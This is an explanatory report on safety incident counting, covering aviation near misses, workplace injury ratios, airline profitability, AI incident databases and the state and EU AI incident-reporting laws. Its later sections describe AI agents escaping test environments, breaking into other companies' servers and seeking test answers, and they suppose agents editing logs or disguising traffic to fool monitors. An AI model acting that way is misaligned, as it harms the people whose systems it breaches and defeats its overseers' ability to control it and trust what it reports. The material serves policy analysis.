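The most important warning about the Boeing 737 MAX was an estimate that the FAA did not make public. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its flight control software, responding to false data from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA told pilots how to respond.

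FAA analysts then estimated the remaining risk. In an analysis dated 3 December, they projected that the software could cause 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing left it unchanged, FlightGlobal reported. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). They also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within 10 seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019).

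The FAA did not ground the aircraft. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The agency later said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, told Congress that the FAA had believed the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America.

Alarming as it was, the estimate was probably too low. Fifteen accidents among 4,800 aircraft is one for every 320 aircraft lifetimes. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, that is one accident per 9,600 years of service. About 350 of these aircraft were flying that winter, so between 3 December and 10 March they accumulated roughly 93 years of service:

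**93 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 1 per cent chance of another fatal accident**

The analysts had probably underestimated the danger, though an event with a 1 per cent chance can happen. The most obvious possible error is their assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to react in time. If 10 in 100 would have failed, the risk would have been ten times higher.

Outsiders knew that the aircraft had a fault and that the FAA had told pilots how to handle it, but not that the agency's analysts expected many more deaths if Boeing didn't fix it. A House committee released the analysis on 11 December 2019, nine months after the second crash. If the FAA had published it a year earlier, airlines and foreign regulators could have questioned the 10-second assumption and decided for themselves whether to keep the aircraft flying.

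### Close passes near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Six weeks later the NTSB disclosed that airliners and helicopters had come close near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows that the count was based on radar data. The voluntary part was ASIAS, the programme through which the FAA and the industry pool safety data.

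In each of the 15,214 events, the aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The number of events was equal to 1.6 per cent of the 944,179 commercial flights that the analysts reviewed. The events were less serious than they sound, because pilots who can see each other are often allowed to keep their own distance. The radar data does not show when they were doing so.

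The more worrying figure is 85, the number of times the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The Board's table gives this as 0.004 per cent of flights, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009 per cent, or about one flight in 11,000. All 85 involved an arriving airliner.

A rough calculation shows what those 85 events could have meant. The jet and the helicopter would touch if their centres passed within about 65 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. If the distances within the 1,500-by-200-foot zone were random, the expected number of collisions over those 39 months would be:

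**85 × (65 ÷ 1,500) × (20 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.4**

That is about one collision every nine years. Pilots steer away from aircraft they see, so the real risk was probably lower. But even a tenth of that rate would be intolerable at an airport that handles hundreds of airline flights a day.

Several organisations held part of the evidence.

| Record | Close calls near the airport | Who could see it before the collision |
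|---|---|---|
| Radar data available to ASIAS | 15,214, including the 85 closest | The FAA and ASIAS analysts |
| FAA flight-track system | 348 within 500 feet, 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Each airline, and ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA and ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential system | 33, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
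| FAA near-collision database | 30, 1987 to March 2021 | Anyone, until 2021 |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

The pilots' 85 reports and the 85 closest passes on radar are different sets of events, although some events may be in both. The public records contained about one event a year, which would not have looked like an emergency at a busy airport. They did include useful accounts, such as one from April 2024 in which an airline captain described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers and asked for better separation.

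An outsider could also have bought aircraft position data from a commercial supplier. But military flights made up 79 per cent of the helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport, and military aircraft may stop broadcasting their positions on sensitive missions. The helicopter in the collision was not broadcasting its position.

### Why nobody acted on the Washington data

The FAA had the radar data but did not count close passes with it until after the collision. No agency had defined how close was too close, so there was no standard figure to track or compare across airports. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that the first estimates of close encounters after the accident conflicted and that the NTSB formed a group to sort out the data.

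Airlines tracked one measure that looked reassuring, but it could not detect events where the jet and the helicopter collided, a few hundred feet above the river. The measure counted how often cockpit equipment instructed pilots to climb or descend away from other traffic. This happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th among the 257 that the FAA tracked. The equipment gives no such instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, to avoid constant alarms near runways.

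Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. Aircraft on a badly designed route can come too close to each other even when no one breaks a rule.

The route was badly designed. A helicopter flying at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet along the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. Of the 523 helicopter flights along that part of the route between January 2024 and January 2025, 49 per cent exceeded the height limit at least once. The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year but could not produce records of any reviews for Washington.

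Some controllers understood the danger without a count. The Air Current describes how, on 24 May 2013, a regional jet heading for the same runway narrowly missed a helicopter in almost exactly the same place. Controllers at the airport then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. Members remembered getting little explanation of why the FAA did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" were for movements on the ground.

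Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its brigade pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision.

FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the NTSB's probable cause includes the FAA's failure to "regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data". The FAA removed the relevant part of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025. In its January 2026 report, the Board asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of such encounters, so that outsiders could see where they were becoming more common.

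### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small events warn of large ones goes back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that the ratio came from 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused a death or major injury, 48,334 caused a minor injury and the rest caused no injury. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle, with major injuries at the top.

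*Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian hospitals, points out that Heinrich's ratio was only an estimate, although people often call it a law. In the 1960s Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at different proportions. Some researchers still use Heinrich's ratio to estimate how many events went unrecorded. The foundry study found one sand-casting explosion in China since 2001 and inferred that there had also been 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones. Because these numbers were calculated from the ratio, they cannot show whether foundries were becoming more dangerous.

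Minor accidents usually outnumber serious ones, but preventing minor accidents reduces serious ones in proportion only if both have the same causes. Suppose a refinery has 290 sprains and 10 vapour releases a year. If better boots and lifting equipment halve the sprains, the total falls from 300 to 155, but the number of vapour releases and the risk of an explosion stay the same.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of recorded injuries per 200,000 hours worked. The researchers found no discernible association between this rate and deaths in 17 years of data. They also found that recorded injuries were almost entirely random, and concluded that comparing companies by their rates was invalid in nearly all practical circumstances.

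That conclusion is right for small firms but too strong for large ones. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but with only one event, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. The hypothetical warehouse with 60 cases and a rate of 8 has a plausible range of about 6.1 to 10.3. Its injury rate is therefore clearly above the warehouse average of 5.5, but that doesn't mean the warehouse is more likely to burn down.

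### Airline profits and safety

Outsiders have also used accident and incident counts to test whether financial pressure makes companies less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin so that the cost of a crash could not explain a low margin.

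In simplified form, the model was:

**expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)**

The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and whether it was based in Alaska. The model also allowed for the large industry-wide fall in accidents over those 30 years. A negative *b* would mean that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents.

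Rose estimated *b* at −0.97, which means that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with about 7 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The evidence in this version was moderate, because chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 7 per cent of the time.

Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average to check whether good management explained both profits and safety. The link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise. An airline tended to have more accidents after years that were financially worse than its own average, which fits the view that financial pressure itself reduces safety. Among the largest airlines, however, Rose found no clear effect on accidents.

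This effect is too small to see in one airline's record. The airlines in the sample averaged 1.3 accidents a year, most of them not fatal, so a 7 per cent increase would add about one accident every ten years. Rose could detect it only by combining hundreds of annual records.

Incidents were far more common than accidents, at 87 per million departures compared with about three, so Rose repeated the analysis with incidents that 26 airlines reported to the FAA between 1981 and 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents the next year among the smaller airlines, and 2 to 3 per cent fewer among medium-sized ones. Six years of incidents clearly showed that the effect varied with an airline's size, which 30 years of accidents had only suggested.

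But for the largest airlines, higher profits went with slightly more reported incidents. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines might report a larger share of their incidents, and the data could not show whether an airline had more incidents or just reported more of them. International flights had only 1 to 5 per cent as many reported incidents as the model predicted for similar domestic flights. Rose thought this was at least partly because the FAA was less likely to detect unreported incidents abroad. If struggling airlines also reported less, as one might expect, the true effect of low profits on small and medium-sized airlines would be larger than Rose's estimate.

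*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used more data from after the government deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, and again reported an inverse relationship. But Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. According to the university, the chance of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that profits were above or below the target. The pattern also held for the 5,829 incidents that the FAA reported over the period.

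Madsen suggested that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, perhaps without realising it. If so, an airline that has already missed its target badly may be safer than one that could still reach it by postponing some maintenance. Investors therefore can't simply assume that falling profits mean more danger. In both Rose's and Madsen's work, incidents followed much the same pattern as accidents, at least outside the largest airlines. This is indirect evidence that airline incidents reflect some of the same risks as accidents, unlike the injury rates that Hallowell and colleagues studied.

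### Whether airlines learn from near misses

A near miss can also make the next accident less likely, if the airline fixes what went wrong. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested this with data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses that showed clear signs of serious danger, but not after other near misses.

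Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from near misses of a recognised type that had already caused accidents. Other near misses could look like successes. In March 2000 a Southwest jet landed too fast and too steeply at Burbank, California, crashed through a fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had made steep, fast approaches there before without trouble, and each safe landing made the practice seem more normal.

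Laboratory research supports the same conclusion. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* quotes work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showing that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and make riskier choices. A long list of near misses can therefore leave a company more confident than a short one would.

Incident counts are also difficult to compare between places. Georgetown describes a month of data in which aircraft on the ground in Atlanta came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times, compared with six times in Minneapolis. The researchers ask whether Atlanta was more dangerous or better at handling aircraft close together. Georgetown says these events were 31 per cent more common in Atlanta, but its traffic figures imply a rate about 11 per cent lower, at 8.3 per 100,000 encounters compared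 with 9.3 in Minneapolis. With so few events, chance could explain either difference.

### Failure to count and failure to act

In these cases the informative precursors were incomplete versions of the accident: vapour escaping from the drum that later exploded, fires starting at power lines, and aircraft passing too close on the same approach. Counts of sprains at Texas City did not measure the risk of an explosion, and counts of cockpit alarms could not measure the risk of a collision below 900 feet, where the alarms stopped. Even a good precursor was more useful for comparing companies or places than for predicting when a disaster would happen, as PG&E's steady 36 fires a month show.

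Failure to count close passes was most clearly to blame in the Washington collision. Radar had recorded them, but nobody added them up until 67 people had died. A public database like the one the NTSB now wants would have allowed a journalist or an airline to count them. OSHA also lacked the right count for Texas City, because it looked at injuries while the data on releases stayed in BP's own records.

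The main problem inside BP and the FAA was how they responded to known risks, more than how they counted incidents. BP had experienced the releases and kept using the drum. The FAA had an estimate of 15 fatal accidents and kept the 737 MAX flying, and it had turned down the Washington controllers' proposals years before anyone counted the close passes. Publishing the numbers would have made those decisions harder to defend but would not necessarily have changed them. PG&E was named in its fire records, and reporters compared them with its competitors' records, but the old line near Paradise stayed in service until its hook broke.

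## AI incident reporting from press databases to the first laws, 2019 to mid-2026

Reporters could compare PG&E with its competitors because California made all three companies file records of their fires. When people began collecting AI failures in about 2019, no law required developers of general-purpose models to report them. Older rules covered some products that used AI, such as medical devices, but most other failures became known only if somebody wrote about them. The first public counts of AI incidents were therefore mostly counts of news stories. Outsiders still depend on these counts because the laws that followed keep individual reports secret.

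### Databases built from the news

Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC, the oldest of the three main collections, in 2019. The initials stand for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Because it covers controversies, its totals can include a school that provokes protests by installing facial recognition, even if the software works perfectly. Volunteers and members of the public suggest cases, and editors write them up from press reports and other public sources.

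The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls starting work on it in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. It was modeled on aviation and nuclear power because both collect their failures systematically. Anyone can submit a link to a published report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. By 2025, the database held more than 1,000 incidents.

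The OECD launched its AI incident monitor in 2023. Software scans news from around the world, groups articles that seem to describe the same event and classifies them. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly have occurred. Its totals run into the thousands, mainly because software can process far more articles than a team of editors.

These differences mean the totals can't be compared. For example, the AI Incident Database could class the hospital agent's cancelled deletion as a near harm, and the OECD's monitor could class it as a hazard, but neither will include it unless somebody publishes an account. The databases copied aviation's practice of archiving failures, but they had no compulsory reports to draw on.

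### Why press counts follow attention

For a press database, detection, reporting and publication usually all depend on whether a journalist hears about an event and thinks it worth a story. Suppose that in one week a chatbot insults a film star and a county's benefits software wrongly rejects 300 claims. Forty outlets cover the insult, but nobody covers the rejected claims until an auditor finds them two years later, so that week's record contains only the trivial incident.

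Totals are also a poor guide to trends. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56 per cent on 2023. Between late 2023 and late 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled from 100 million to 300 million, according to OpenAI, so incidents per user fell by almost half. Neither change is good evidence that AI became safer or more dangerous, because the share of failures that reached the press could easily have changed by more.

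McGregor writes that the editors also still constantly refine their criteria for admitting incidents. This is sensible for a young field, but a rise from one year to the next may partly reflect the editors' decisions. The database is a very useful collection of cases, but it can't measure how often AI causes harm, although McGregor calls it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world".

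Press coverage captures some harms better than others. McGregor points out that The Guardian used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. People who lose money to a fake video call can complain to the police, their bank or a newspaper. When an AI agent gets out of its test environment, the only witnesses may be a few engineers with no reason to tell the press.

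Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A press database would show these as a cluster of new incidents, although they came to light because people were looking harder.

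### Why companies kept their records to themselves

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but concedes that after eight years they largely have not, and gives liability as the main reason. A plaintiff has to establish a harm, and an honest account of what went wrong and why is the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer most wants. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. A lawyer at an AI company could reasonably conclude that a detailed incident log was a risk.

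Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That would probably make products safer, but outsiders would still know little about the incidents, roughly like people living near the Texas City refinery before its 2005 explosion.

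The FAA eased a similar problem for pilots by waiving some penalties for those who report to NASA. AI developers have no equivalent protection. California's law exempts their reports from public-records requests but does not guarantee that prompt reporting will reduce a penalty or keep the underlying facts out of court.

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because governments have decades of practice in sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less to it. Counting harms is politically harder. Even so, California based its first reporting duty mainly on harms, and set the threshold high enough that companies will rarely have to report any.

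### California's four critical safety incidents

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its reporting duty took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total. A company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

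California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds. The table mentions a model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its output.

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | A similar event that does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
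| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | A foreign spy agency copies the weights and nobody is hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Yes, but property damage can be enough | An unsupervised AI cyberattack costs companies $200 million and injures nobody |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | An agent escapes and damages another company's servers |
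| A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | An agent breaks a rule openly, or deceives a customer |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of four things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

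The $1 billion figure is a thousand times the property damage that triggers a report to the Chemical Safety Board. The law does not make clear whether a smaller harm of the same type could count as a catastrophic risk coming true. The $200 million cyberattack is in the right-hand column based on the more natural reading, which a developer's lawyers will presumably share.

Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss, and it is narrow. An agent might, for example, edit its own activity log so that the developer's monitoring software does not detect a forbidden command. The developer need not report this if it happened in a test designed to provoke such deception. Outside such a test, the developer must report it only if the manner of the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the initial judgement and has nothing like the NRC's models to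 base it on.

The law's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition, which includes theft of the weights if it causes loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not add to what the company must report. An employee could therefore work full time on preventing a type of theft that the employer would never have to disclose.

### What California receives and what it releases

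A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A pipeline operator has one hour. A short deadline helps responders but does little to improve incident counts, because late reports are still counted. The counts depend far more on the definition of an incident.

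The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require developers to report how many agent runs they carried out, so the state could count incidents but not calculate a rate. Members of the public can also submit reports confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

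Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This could be valuable, because companies often use their strongest models internally before customers get them. But the summaries concern risk more than events, so a developer could conclude that the risk is low and summarise its reasoning without listing that quarter's failures.

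Both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. Legislators said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. After weighing trade secrets and security, the office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but this gives journalists and investors no right to see them.

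From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes these reports as public summaries, but the law only requires the office to send them to the legislature and the governor. If the first report counts two incidents, outsiders will not know whether both happened at the same company. The count could also be zero even if there had been hundreds of containment failures, as long as nobody was hurt.

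The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each failure to report. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report incidents, but the law's penalty section does not mention them.

The law could also cover near misses if companies promise to report them. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be penalized for not following it. A developer that promised in its framework to disclose every containment failure would therefore have a legal reason to do so. But its competitors could avoid that duty by promising less. Ortega identified the same weakness in reporting based on companies' own safety arguments.

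*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the law's general design. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The report adds that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The law's definition of an incident lets the state check the few events that companies must report, but leaves it with much less information for judging whether those events are becoming more likely.

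### New York and Illinois

New York came close to adopting a wider duty. An early version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, bill S6953-A, would have required large developers to report "safety incidents". These included a frontier model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the escape or theft of its weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. No injury was required, but the event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

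Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something much closer to California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her proposal gave companies 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline that can also start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite most of it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

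The rewritten law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. The legislators kept the short deadline but lost the broad definition, which would have been more useful for counting near misses. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the change a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", California's influence on other states.

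Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same four-part definition. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The duties on safety frameworks and audits begin in 2028.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
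| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Individual reports open to public-records requests? | No | No | No |
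| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual anonymised totals | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

New York's "reasonable belief" standard improves on California's wording and on the FAA's rule for aircraft manufacturers. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours also run from when a developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief, so the developer gains less by delaying a formal conclusion.

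New York's new office, known as DIGIT, can also reject a developer's proposed schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, whereas California lets the developer set any reasonable schedule. By mid-November 2026, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, and New York's Attorney General had announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

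Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent firm, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, not the one on incident reporting, so the auditor does not directly have to check whether the company reported everything it should have. Auditors will still see how the company identifies incidents, because its framework has to describe that process. An outsider might learn from the audit that a company detects incidents poorly, and would then have good reason to distrust a low incident count.

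All three laws would let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if one existed. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework. New York requires developers that follow a federal standard to send the state copies of their reports, but California and Illinois do not. Incidents could therefore disappear from those two states' annual totals if companies switched to federal reporting.

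In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the free-market American Enterprise Institute compared the three states and called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The argument is stronger for the published frameworks than for incidents, because in all three states developers report incidents to officials, and the public gets a total at least a year after the reporting duty begins.

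Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law for covering too few models. The law's computing threshold does not account for how much autonomy an agent has, where it works or which tools it can use. A developer that releases its model's weights may never learn what happens when other people run the model on their own machines. They want reporting duties to cover the companies that deploy a model as well as the one that trained it. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that there is no agreed standard for describing an AI incident.

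These three states may set the rules for much of the country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with European privacy law. That could make 72 hours the normal American deadline, but it would not make more kinds of event reportable, because all three states define reportable events the same way.

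### The European Union

The EU's duty started earlier, on 2 August 2025, when Article 55 of the AI Act began to apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

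A serious incident under the Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is broader than the American one. It has no billion-dollar threshold, and it covers breaches of fundamental rights that injure no one. A model that caused an employer to reject applicants because of their ethnicity could qualify under the EU definition but would not under California's.

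Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days, but the Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. Companies can choose to sign the Code to show that they comply. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to, and runs from when the provider becomes aware of that involvement.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
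| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The cybersecurity row matters most for containment failures, because a breach can be serious without anyone being hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed by August 2025, and xAI had signed the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it is bound by the duty in Article 55 but not by the Code's deadlines.

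Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Providers of these systems must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if it may have caused a death, or within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules it depends on until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay makes little difference to frontier developers' own tests, because a general-purpose model under test is not normally a high-risk system.

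By December 2026, Article 55 was in force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article requires anyone to publish the incident reports.

### One escaped agent under each law

A developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased frontier model on programming tasks. One agent finds a badly configured internet connection, logs in to a university's server with a password it found online, copies a file that helps with its task and stops. An engineer notices the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the university spends $20,000 checking its systems.

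In California, the developer probably has nothing to report, because nobody took the model's weights, the damage is far below $1 billion and the loss of control injured no one. It might have to report if the agent had also disguised its traffic to fool the developer's monitors. The test measured programming skill and was not designed to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the disguise demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer decided that the disguise did not, the state might never know that the question had come up.

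If the same event happened in January 2027, the result would be the same under the Illinois and New York laws, but it would come faster. New York's law also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover an unreleased model that had never left California. The early New York bill would have come much closer to covering this event, because the agent acted on its own and the developer's controls failed. The remaining question would have been whether the escape showed an increased risk of critical harm.

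European law is harder to apply. If the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer that has signed the Code has five days to report it, but the theft of one file may not be serious enough. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, so the developer could argue that Article 55 does not apply, although signatories to the Code are also expected to manage systemic risks during development. If the file held students' medical records, the case for reporting a breach of fundamental rights would be stronger.

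| Regime | Must the developer report the escape? | To whom | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Probably not, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that showed higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | At most as part of an anonymised total |
| New York, from 2027 | Same test, if the model is within the law's scope | Department of Financial Services | At most as part of an anonymised total |
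| Illinois, from 2027 | Same test | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | At most as part of an anonymised total |
| EU Article 55 and Code, in force | Arguable, and depends on the seriousness of the breach and the exemption for testing | AI Office | The law does not require it |
| EU Article 73 | No, because the model is not a high-risk system | National authority | No report to publish |
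| Press databases | No duty | Anyone can submit a published account | Yes, if someone has already made it public |

American states also require organisations to notify people after certain breaches of their personal data, so the university might have to write to students if the file contained their Social Security numbers. The letters would have to explain that someone had obtained their data, but the university might not know that the intruder was an AI agent unless the developer told it.

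## How AI containment failures became known, 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had found an intruder in its systems and worked out that it was an AI agent, but could not tell whose. OpenAI identified whose it was five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. By mid-October OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute had disclosed several other containment failures, some months old. No AI law required any of them to tell the public.

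### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. On 8 July some agents got online and looked for answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It had also contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

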